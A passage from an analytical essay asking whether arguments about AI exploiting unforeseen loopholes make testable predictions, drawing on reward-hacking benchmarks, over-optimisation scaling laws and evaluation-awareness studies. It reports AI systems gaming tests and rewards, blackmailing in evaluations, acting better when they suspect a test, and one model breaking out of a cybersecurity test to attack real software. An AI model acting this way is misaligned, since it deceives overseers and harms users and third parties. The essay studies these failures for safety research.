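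*Teaching Claude why*, a summary from Anthropic, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had a perfect score on the blackmail test, whereas the earlier Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96 percent of the time. Less than three months after Kutasov and colleagues published their work, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of its cybersecurity test. This shows that a perfect score on one test can reveal little about behaviour in another setting. It isn't a case of a patched system moving to a neighbouring loophole, since nothing suggests that training against blackmail caused it.

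In a post about cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that reliably identifying the most concerning behaviour before release remains challenging, and that reducing reward hacking in training becomes harder as models advance. These remarks are not measurements, but they come from people with access to far more training results than outsiders have, and they support a higher graded estimate for systems whose safety depends on training alone.

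### New kinds of exploit and new cases of old ones

Most of these rates are weak evidence about unforeseen loopholes. Zhong and colleagues wrote the contradictory tests themselves, and Anthropic made the holes in its sandboxes. The testers may not have known exactly what a model would do, but they knew what kind of failure they were looking for, so rates such as 76 percent and 3 percent are for known kinds of exploit.

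This kind of loophole is also old. As Zhong and colleagues recall, a 1998 paper described a program that evolved ways to land a simulated aircraft. The program found that a very large force would overflow the simulator's arithmetic and register as zero, which earned a perfect score. Changing what "equal" means to pass a coding test is a different trick, and it may have surprised the first person who saw a model use it, but it also exploits the program that keeps score. A designer who had considered that general possibility could have hidden the tests without foreseeing the specific trick.

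Zhong and colleagues drew up four categories of cheats after reading the records, then used an AI model to sort the cheats into them. Because the model could not add new categories, the results can't be used to count the kinds seen exactly once, which the Good–Turing estimate requires. To measure surprise directly, a team could ask outside experts, before a test begins, to list every kind of exploit they expect. The team would then count the exploits that fit nothing on the list and divide by the number of trials.

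The AISI incident is harder to classify because it was a new case of a known kind of failure, yet it affected real people. People had worried for years about agents exceeding their instructions, but AISI evidently did not expect these particular actions, or it would not have left the internet connected. The incident supports the graded claim and the design rule but is not evidence of unknown unknowns. Anthropic reported a similar case in the Mythos 5.1 system card, in which an outside tester saw the model use a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated that incident low in severity.

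Developers learn from such cases and add them to their tests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the company broadened its alignment testing to include impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. This should help it catch repeats, but exploit rates on these tests can fall from one model to the next while the chance of a new kind of exploit stays the same. The drop from 39 to 3 percent in the weakened sandbox is good evidence that Anthropic reduced a known problem, and much weaker evidence about problems nobody has thought to test for.

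Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) forecasts the risks from known and undiscovered misalignment separately. The company judged the expected harm from known misalignment to be low, and considered it very unlikely that its models had severe, undiscovered misalignment across many situations. It had no direct rate for undiscovered misalignment, so it relied on its experience with earlier models, its knowledge of how it had trained the current ones, and its tests of them. It acknowledged that a model's tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that some forms of misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expected.

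A proponent of the strong claim would say much the same about those limitations, but Anthropic's forecast, unlike the strong claim, can change. In the September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after a series of incidents. Someone who holds a graded claim should respond to bad news this way, although without numbers outsiders can't tell whether the increase was large enough.

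## Does the argument make testable claims about capability thresholds?

Proponents can also answer the charge by predicting how exploits will change as AI systems become more capable. In the AIXI and heroin examples, the system behaves well until it can get more by behaving badly. If real systems act the same way, there should be capability thresholds, levels of ability above which a kind of exploit appears or becomes common.

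### What a threshold claim has to state

A testable version has this form:

If C(A) > c, then r(A, T, S) > f.

Here A is an AI system, C(A) is its score on a named measure of capability, and r(A, T, S) is its loophole rate for exploits of kind T under test conditions S. The claim is that systems that score above c commit exploits of kind T in more than a fraction f of their opportunities. The proponent has to specify every term before the test. A single system that scores above c and has a loophole rate clearly below f then refutes the claim.

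"Capable enough" doesn't specify how capability is measured or how much is needed, so it has the same fault as Herley's "sufficiently motivated attacker". A threshold claim also has to include a prediction for systems below the threshold. If weak systems already exploit loopholes at the rate predicted for strong ones, finding that rate in strong systems isn't evidence of a capability threshold.

The test conditions include how much time the system has to explore. In one experiment in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten games of the word puzzle Wordle in a row, with memory of earlier games, in a setting where they could find the hidden solution. Three models often took several games to discover this way of cheating, and then almost always used it again. Two others never discovered it. A test that stopped after one game would have missed much of the cheating.

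*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in testing language models, also recommends reporting details such as the number of independent runs, the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit, whether the system could inspect the scoring code, and whether the behaviour continues after someone closes the loophole. It warns against inferring an effect of model size from the exploit rates of different models.

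Here are three versions that could fail. The figures are invented, and no proponent has endorsed them.

1. On office-style computer tasks with shortcuts available, every model that completes at least 85 percent of the tasks will take a forbidden shortcut in more than 5 percent of runs.
2. If developers train models of several sizes by the same method on the same flawed reward, the largest will do worse than the smallest at what the developers wanted.
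3. Developers train agents in a simulation of the AIXI example, with the same rewards for obedience and for seizing the button. Agents that can seize the button at least 20 percent of the time when told to try will do so unprompted in more than half of runs. Agents that succeed less than 5 percent of the time will leave it alone in at least 95 percent of runs.

The third version is most closely tied to the theory, because the break-even point of about 10 percent follows from the objective. It also measures capability (what the agent can do on request) separately from the exploit (what it does unprompted), so researchers don't label a system capable only after it misbehaves.

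### Over-optimising a learned reward

Researchers at OpenAI published an early measurement of how exploitation grows with optimisation. Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second model that has learned from comparisons of answers to predict which ones people prefer. Its predictions are imperfect, so a high score doesn't guarantee a good answer.

Because human judgements are expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

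They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the language model itself to earn more proxy reward. They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is larger the further the optimised answers have moved from the original model's. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold score R followed

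R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. In both cases the gold score rises, reaches a peak and then falls, while the proxy score goes on rising.

For best-of-n sampling, the peak is at d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. Choosing from 60,000 answers lowers the score only to about 1.16, and choosing from about 200 billion brings it back to zero. The decline in this example is gradual, so the peak is a threshold only in the sense that optimising past it lowers the gold score.

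Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and then tested it on up to 60,000, so it was an advance prediction that could have failed. They also thought a larger language model might over-optimise much sooner, but models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) reached their peaks at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same.

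These results support the argument's claim about optimisation, but not its claim about the capability of the system doing the exploiting. Two model sizes are too few to settle the second claim, and the larger model was far too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might break down once models could do that, but they didn't say at what level of capability.

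*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later extended the formulas to training methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

The position of the peak also depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, analysed a simplified model where the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

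√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence. Beyond K ≈ log M, more optimisation brings no further benefit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it doubles the useful amount of optimisation but raises the best achievable improvement by only about 41 percent.

They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the square-root formula fitted closely. For their smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well. They chose among existing answers rather than training a language model, so the result may not carry over to reinforcement learning. But if the safe amount of optimisation depends on the data behind the reward, a threshold claim that mentions only the system's capability is incomplete.

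### Sudden shifts in behaviour

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) looked for sudden declines, which give developers less time to notice a problem than gradual ones. They built four simulated environments (road traffic, Covid-19 response, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid) and wrote nine flawed rewards for them. They trained agents on each flawed reward, varying the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and scored the agents on a "true" reward.

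In the best-known case, the agent was meant to shorten the average commute but was rewarded for the average speed of the cars. Small agents learned to merge a car smoothly onto a motorway. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road, where it no longer slowed the traffic. This raised the average speed, but the people in the stopped car never reached their destination.

| Environment | Flawed rewards | Larger agents did worse on the true reward | The change was sudden |
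|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Covid-19 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Diabetes | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Sudden shifts therefore appeared in two of the four environments and with four of the nine rewards. The second invented prediction, that the largest model does worse at what the developers wanted, would have been right for five rewards and wrong for four. It would have been wrong in Riverraid, for example, where the flawed reward was for staying alive without shooting. Larger agents flew better and so also scored more points, which was the true aim.

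This is good evidence that capability thresholds can exist, but not that they usually do. Pan and colleagues wrote the flaws themselves, so most of the exploits were of kinds they expected. An apparent exception was a bug in the Riverraid simulator that let some agents survive by holding the plane still at the start, but larger agents did not generally do worse in that environment.

Pan and colleagues also located each shift after seeing the results. They concluded that extrapolating trends would not catch every case, and tried to detect misbehaving agents by comparing their actions with those of a trusted agent. Each detector did worse than chance, or only slightly better, on at least one task.

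### Warning signs in a language model

More recent work suggests that a shift can have warning signs. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on programming problems, using an automatic test with three loopholes. One allowed the model to submit an object that counts as equal to anything. The pass rate on this test rose to 86 percent. On a complete test, it peaked at 49 percent after about 100 training steps and then fell to 12 percent, much like the gold score in Gao and colleagues' work. Sustained cheating began only around step 164, after this peak.

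At each stage, the researchers also showed the model the same set of cheating solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the test would accept it, and how it exploited the test. The share of solutions for which the model gave good answers to all three questions rose above 35 percent about 40 steps before sustained cheating began. Among versions of the model that cheated less than 5 percent of the time, those with high scores on these questions were cheating 37 percent of the time 20 steps later, compared with 5 percent for those with low scores.

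The researchers chose the 35 percent mark to describe their results, so it is not yet a successful forecast. Another team could test it as a forecast by setting the mark before training a different model.

The same experiment tested the heroin story. Around step 180, when the model was cheating 40 percent of the time, the researchers closed two of the three loopholes and continued training. Sixty steps later, the model was using the remaining loophole in 49 to 61 percent of attempts, depending on which one they had left open. That was more than its earlier rate for all three together. Its cheating had been increasing anyway, but this is clearer evidence than ImpossibleBench provided that a model will move to a neighbouring loophole. The researchers had left that loophole open, though, so the result doesn't show that a model will find one nobody knows about.

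Training on the complete test cut cheating to 3 percent. When Beigi and colleagues brought back the flawed test, sustained cheating returned within 22 steps. The model had apparently retained what it had learned about the exploits, even though it had mostly stopped using them.

### More capable models that exploit less

Other recent results count against a simple threshold. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models tasks such as analysing logs and speeding up programs, with shortcuts available but honest solutions possible. Each task also had a harder version that required more honest work and offered the same shortcuts. These are the results for six of the models:

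| Model | Tasks completed | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

The first invented prediction fails here. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 both completed more than 85 percent of the tasks, and the 95 percent confidence interval for their exploit rates went no higher than 1.3 percent. Across all 13 models, the correlation between task completion and exploit rate was about 0.26, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models.

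Training seems to matter more. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and their initial training, but R1-Zero then went through extensive reinforcement learning. It completed slightly more tasks than V3 and used exploits 23 times as often. Thaman cautions that the two models' later training differed in other ways too.

Exploit rates rose on the harder tasks for all 13 models. The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be convincing individually, but the overall pattern is strong. The median honest solution took 23 tool calls on the harder tasks, compared with 12 on the standard ones. Thaman concludes that models start to exploit when honest work becomes complicated enough relative to the shortcut. On this account, the threshold is one of task difficulty, and a more capable model would reach it at a higher difficulty.

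A training experiment in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) supports this explanation. Two small models had begun to solve problems honestly and then gone back to cheating. When the researchers made the problems easier, the stronger model stayed honest, but the weaker one still relapsed. When they limited how many correct solutions could earn a reward, both models relapsed sooner. The stronger model exploited less because it could earn enough reward by solving the problems honestly.

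Greater capability can therefore make an agent either more or less likely to cheat. Suppose a weak agent succeeds at a task 20 percent of the time if it works honestly and 5 percent of the time if it cheats. For a stronger agent the rates are 40 and 60 percent, and for a still stronger one they are 95 and 90 percent. An agent that chooses the method more likely to succeed would cheat only at the middle level. On a harder task, the strongest agent might cheat too.

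The AIXI example doesn't have this second turning point, because obedience can never earn more than a tenth of the available reward. Proponents who expect exploits to increase without limit therefore have to explain why honest work will continue to earn less reward than the exploit. They may be able to for open-ended goals, where there is always more to gain, but the explanation is less convincing when the goal is a program that either works or doesn't.

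Two other coding benchmarks give mixed evidence. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found no significant overall trend in cheating over time on 154 hard programming problems. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones cheated less. But the problems stayed the same while the models improved, so the researchers couldn't rule out that cheating had only moved to harder tasks. Thaman's results make that more plausible.

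*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to build 30 systems, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not tests that combined the features. The paper measured exploitation as the difference between the pass rates on the visible and hidden tests. This difference was smaller for stronger models, and its 90th percentile grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. Giving agents more attempts did not reliably reduce the difference and sometimes increased it.

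This measure mixes exploits with honest failures. One agent exploited the tests by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the answers. But an agent that builds each feature honestly and can't make them work together also gets a large difference. Stronger models may therefore have looked better on SpecBench because they were better programmers, whether or not they were less likely to cheat.

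Low rates in weak models can be misleading too. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which tested models on small text-based worlds, found that some apparently safe behaviour came from misunderstanding the task. A weak model may leave a loophole alone because it has not understood enough to use it. (How far results from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones is a separate question.)

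### A stronger searcher in software security

The argument also assumes that a stronger searcher finds what designers missed. Computer security offers a test of this assumption outside alignment, because AI models now search real software for flaws. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview and distinguished finding a flaw from turning a known flaw into a working attack.

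Mythos Preview was clearly better at cybersecurity tasks. Epoch AI combined about 15 security benchmarks into one index and put the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Serious flaws recorded at 21 major organisations were 142 percent above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May. The model had also found subtle bugs that had survived for years in heavily tested software. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for organisations to search their code, so the increase may reflect more searching rather than a more capable model. One security company said that even small open models could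 recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, provided something closer to a controlled test because they had reportedly already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than the earlier tools had. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered the model as good as elite human researchers but said it had not found entirely new kinds of flaw.

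These cases support a modest version of the premise. Capable searchers find flaws that designers missed, but how many remain depends on how well the designers have searched. Curl's developers had strong tools, whereas the designer in Arbital's heroin story never gets help from a comparable AI. But one well-checked program isn't enough to show that defenders will generally keep up.

The jump in attack-building also matters for unforeseen loopholes. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, two companies that used Mythos Preview, reported that it could chain minor flaws into a serious attack. A designer might know about each flaw and never consider the combination. But people had asked the model to look for attacks, so these results don't show whether it would do so unprompted.

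Researchers could separate the effect of a model's capability from the effect of search effort by giving two models the same budget and the same code, then counting the confirmed flaws each one finds. A proponent could predict that the model with the higher score on a named benchmark will find at least twice as many serious flaws in programs that earlier tools have already checked. The prediction would fail if both models found about the same number.

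### Who has set thresholds, and what a failure would mean

Security forecasters already make predictions specific enough to be wrong. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, then shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. Those rates imply growth of about 2.8 and 5.9 times a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded the faster trend. However, these forecasts were about ability, not about how often a system would exploit its designers' mistakes.

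Proponents of the strong claim have not done the same in the texts where they set out the argument. Pan and colleagues came closer in 2022, when they suggested that reward hacking would become more pronounced as models grew, "in the absence of countermeasures". They gave a direction but no number. The lower rates of reward hacking in some recent Claude models don't refute their suggestion, because Anthropic trained those models to behave better, which is a countermeasure.

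Experimenters found most of the thresholds in this literature after looking at their results. Critics have also supplied predictions on the proponents' behalf. Barnett and colleagues, for example, wrote that the theory would most naturally predict that AIs would be caught plotting. A proponent can fairly reject a threshold that the theory doesn't imply, but should then say which one it does imply.

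If a proponent named a capability level c as the threshold and a system above c behaved well, that would refute the threshold claim and should lower the graded estimate for similar systems at that level. The strong claim could still be true, because the fatal level might be higher or a different loophole might be the fatal one.

Finding no exploit should lower confidence in the strong claim by an amount that depends on where the proponent expected the threshold to be. Suppose you give a 50 percent probability to the claim that a particular design will eventually fail, and you think that, if it will, the threshold is equally likely to be at any of ten steps on a capability scale. If the tests never miss an exploit, your probability should fall to 33 percent after five steps without one, and to 9 percent after nine.

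Suppose instead that you had put half of the threshold's probability beyond the tenth step. Even if the design passed all ten, your probability would fall only to 33 percent, and no further result on that scale could reduce it. Proponents can therefore make part of their belief testable by saying how much of their probability lies within the measurable range.

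## Which disappointing results may the argument explain away?

A proponent who names a threshold and then sees the prediction fail still has a way out, because no prediction follows from a theory alone. Suppose someone predicts that a certain model will exploit a loophole in more than 5 percent of runs. The prediction depends on the theory (T) that capable systems exploit loopholes. It also assumes that the model won't suspect a test (A₁), that the loophole is within its reach (A₂) and that testers will notice an exploit (A₃). The reasoning is

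(T and A₁ and A₂ and A₃) → exploits in more than 5 percent of runs.

If the exploits don't appear, at least one of the four is false, but the proponent can't work out which from logic alone. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in 1906. An experiment can refute a group of hypotheses without showing which one is false, so supporters can always keep their favourite by rejecting another.

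Defenders of a theory are sometimes right to explain away a disappointing result. In the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was not following the path predicted by Newton's theory. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and rejected the assumption that all the planets were known. He calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and in 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within about one degree of that spot. Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but astronomers searched for it and never found it.

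The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a test for such rescues in 1970. A rescue is acceptable if it makes a new, checkable prediction, and better still if the prediction comes true. It is a bad sign if the rescue only explains away the failure. By this standard, Vulcan was as acceptable a proposal as Neptune because Le Verrier told people where to look, even though he was wrong about Vulcan. Claiming after the failed searches that Vulcan was invisible would have failed the test.

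### Did the model behave because it suspected a test?

When a model passes a test, a proponent can say that it behaved well only because it suspected a test. Such suspicion is common. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that, in tests before release, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the same figure.

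The 96 percent figure makes the excuse possible but doesn't support it. A model can consider that it may be in a test without believing it, or believe it without changing its behaviour. A model that would have behaved well anyway could have produced the same figure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Nayan and colleagues that the ability to recognise a test varies independently of the ability to act on that recognition.

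The excuse that a model behaved well because it suspected a test can be checked. If the excuse is right, the model should behave better when someone tells it about the test and worse when it is less suspicious. It should also keep cheating in work that doesn't look like a test.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) checked some of this in a small experiment in November 2026. It gave Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, but the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task by using a scoring flaw that nobody had put there as a trap.

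The excuse therefore passes Lakatos's test for Fable 5.2, at least provisionally, but it explains very little for Fable 5.1, so a proponent needs separate evidence for it with each model. The evidence is also thin. peralice did the work in a couple of days, called it very tentative, and chose the added line because it had looked the most revealing in earlier experiments. The line may also have worked as a hint to behave, whatever the model had suspected before reading it.

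Larger studies disagree about how much awareness of a test changes a model's behavior. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research in which models misbehaved more when the researchers removed their awareness of the test. But according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found in 2026 that when reasoning models say they are in a test, it has little effect on what they do. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites their paper alongside one from the AI company Goodfire with a nearly opposite title, *Verbalized eval awareness inflates measured safety*.

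Awareness of a test could even make models look worse than they are. The sycophancy paper, as its title suggests, is about models that act misaligned because researchers seem to want it. A proponent therefore can't assume that awareness always makes a model look better, which is why cheema criticised Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2. Anthropic counted the audit transcripts in which awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice, but gave little or no estimate of whether it made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

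### Suspicion that the model doesn't mention

The excuse that a model suspected a test is harder to check when the model never mentions one. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) looked for such mentions in tests with loopholes and found them extremely rare. It added that models are probably sometimes aware of a test without writing this down. That is plausible, but a proponent who blames silent suspicion for every clean result, and never looks for it, makes the argument untestable, like someone who insists that the planet Vulcan exists but is invisible.

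Researchers can look for evaluation awareness inside the model. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They computed a score from each model's internal activity that was meant to separate test questions from ordinary conversations. At each model's best layer, a randomly chosen test question scored as more test-like than a randomly chosen conversation more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Yet at least 93.9 percent of the models' answers contained no sign of awareness, and the score correlated only weakly (below 0.19) with whether an answer contained one.

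A model's silence is therefore weak evidence that it suspects nothing. But the test questions were mathematics problems and questions about honesty, which differ from everyday chat in many ways, so the score may partly reflect differences in style. Heidari and colleagues also didn't measure whether the internal signal made the models behave better.

Hua and colleagues came closer to answering that question in 2025. They trained a model to behave differently whenever it recognised a test. When they then adjusted its internal activity, it behaved during the test as it did with real users. The result shows that a proponent who blames a model's hidden suspicion can propose an experiment. Because the researchers trained the difference into the model, we can't tell from this result how often it arises naturally.

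### How much can suspicion excuse?

A clean record is still evidence even if the model almost always suspects a test, as long as it sometimes doesn't. Suppose a badly disposed model always behaves when it suspects a test and misbehaves half the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of runs, it misbehaves in 2 percent of all runs (half of the remaining 4 percent). Its chance of getting through 100 runs without misbehaving is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percent.

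A well-disposed model would always get through, so the clean record favours good disposition by about 7.5 to 1. Someone who had thought the model 30 percent likely to be badly disposed should now think it about 5 percent likely. Three runs with a model that never suspected anything would have been slightly stronger evidence, so suspicion has destroyed about 97 percent of the value of the test. If the model was silently suspicious in the other 4 percent too, it has destroyed all of it. (Only the 96 percent comes from AISI.)

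More realistic tests would help, but *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that some suspicion may come from the task itself. Many of the risks the study tests for arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't yet do, so a well-informed model could reasonably suspect a test however convincing the details are.

Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that refused to issue an alignment assessment of a new model because the model mentioned the test so often. A proponent could also decline to draw a conclusion from such a result, but would then have to leave their estimate of the odds of misalignment unchanged. A model's suspicion that it is being tested can undermine a good result, but it is evidence of bad motives only if the model behaves worse when it doesn't suspect a test.

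Anthropic also acknowledged, as a limitation of its August 2026 risk report, that test awareness might be more common than it believed. In October, XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that the company and AISI disagreed about whether improved training or awareness of the test explained why newer models had behaved better than Mythos 5 in a replayed security test. The two explanations predict different behaviour in work that the models believe is real, so evidence could eventually settle the disagreement.

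### When a model's defenders use the same excuse

People who think a model is safe can also blame a bad result on what the model believed about the test. When Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of AISI's cybersecurity test and attacked real people's software, it often wrote in its reasoning that the people were simulated. A defender could say that the model would never have done this to anyone it thought was real.

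If this excuse is right, the model will hold back when it recognises its targets are real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) checked this in simulated copies of the original test. Mythos 5 gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less often.

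The excuse implied a testable prediction, which turned out to be false. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A critic who accepts that a model might misbehave only because it thinks nothing is real should also accept that it might behave well only because it thinks someone is watching, though either explanation needs experimental evidence.

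### Do weak systems tell us little about strong ones?

A proponent can accept that today's models behave well, even in real use, and still say that this tells us little about much more capable ones. Yudkowsky defended this view on 4 May 2026 in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence). He argues that people have to learn how to survive a superintelligence entirely from experiments on systems too weak to kill everyone, and that being safe to test already makes those systems different from the dangerous kind. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether you can trust them with a billion.

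Yudkowsky's main example of testing that fell short is NASA's Mars Observer, an $813 million probe launched in September 1992. NASA lost contact with it after 330 days in flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess was that a valve had leaked fuel and oxidiser vapour, which built up in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had earlier probes to learn from, excellent physics and vacuum chambers, but no test on Earth reproduced eleven months of slow leakage without gravity. Yudkowsky stresses that all this knowledge helped the probe come close to succeeding, but that it still failed.

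The example shows that careful testing can miss a fatal flaw, but not how often it does. Yudkowsky's essay also describes Viking 1, which worked on Mars for six years before a faulty software update ended contact, and says that space probes succeed more often than not. His case therefore depends on his view that developers understand the inside of an AI far less well than NASA understood a valve, and that the step to superintelligence is far larger than the step from a vacuum chamber to space.

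### The argument over how much carries over

In the comments, a reader, habryka, collected earlier statements by four researchers and said they misrepresented Yudkowsky's point. Paul Christiano had accused Yudkowsky of conflating the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can't learn anything about it from earlier failures. Christiano accepted the first claim and rejected the second. Sam Marks had written that talk of a "first critical try" downplays trial and error on less dangerous systems. Joe Carlsmith had pointed out that people still learn from failures that don't kill everyone, and might, for example, catch an AI trying to take over.

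Buck Shlegeris had made a different objection in an exchange with Yudkowsky. He argued that every safety test differs from real use in some way, so a proponent has to explain which change matters and why, not just say that conditions will change. Shlegeris agreed that gaining the ability to seize power is a frightening change if the AI is already working against people, because it may have been waiting for its chance. If the AI isn't working against anyone, he saw much less reason to expect things to go wrong at that point.

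One commenter defended Yudkowsky by saying that he had never denied that people learn from weaker systems, but had denied that they will learn enough. Another replied that this leaves a quantitative disagreement about how much carries over to stronger systems, and that the essay doesn't resolve it. A third thought the essay showed that alignment could be an extremely hard problem, which is a much weaker conclusion than Yudkowsky's.

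Marks agreed that the disagreement was about quantity. In a reply that is evidently his, he said that each level of capability carries some probability of an irreversible catastrophe, and that work on weaker systems can lower it substantially. With invented numbers, a 10 percent risk at each of five levels gives a 41 percent chance of catastrophe overall. If preparation cuts the risk at each level to 2 percent, the overall chance falls to about 10 percent. Both figures are compatible with having only one chance to survive each level.

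A simple calculation shows how much depends on the amount that carries over. Suppose you give a design a 50 percent chance of failing in a strong system, and you first test it in a weak one. Let *t* be the probability that the weak system's result also holds for the strong one. Otherwise the test tells you nothing. Your new probability of failure is

(1 − *t*) × 50 percent after a clean test, and

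*t* × 100 percent + (1 − *t*) × 50 percent after a failed one.

If *t* is 0.9, a clean test lowers your estimate to 5 percent and a failed one raises it to 95. If *t* is 0.1, the estimates are 45 and 55 percent. A low *t* discounts weak models' bad behaviour as much as their good behaviour, a problem that S.K.'s reply also faced. A proponent who discounts only the good behaviour, because they think weak models conceal their aims, needs the same kind of evidence as one who attributes good behaviour to test awareness.

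In the exchange with Shlegeris, Yudkowsky gave rough numbers. He imagined two dozen things changing between the safe systems and the deadly ones. Developers notice early signs of twelve and think of another six, but the last six surprise them. Two thirds of their solutions still work after the surprise and one third fail, and he concluded that everyone dies.

A reader objected that this need not follow if the solutions back each other up. Suppose there are three safeguards, each with an independent two-thirds chance of holding. The chance of success is about 30 percent if all three must hold, and about 96 percent if any one is enough. The reader is right, but a capable system that defeats one safeguard may be able to defeat the others in the same way, so their failures may not be independent.

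By Lakatos's test, "weak systems tell us little" is a poor defence of the argument until someone specifies how little. Researchers could then check the claim, at least for the steps between existing models, by recording which safety measures work on one generation and testing them unchanged on the next. A proponent might predict that at least a third will fail each time. If nearly all kept working through several large jumps in capability, the proponent should raise *t* for the next jump. The final step to superintelligence could still be different, as Yudkowsky believes, but that claim would need its own argument.

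### Saying in advance what would count

Herley's remedy for security claims is to agree in advance what a result would mean, which also guards against convenient excuses. AISI did some of this in May 2026, when it published a report on how people might lose the ability to oversee AI systems. The report forecast a direction of change, which could have turned out wrong. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) then tracked the properties that make oversight possible and found that many were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

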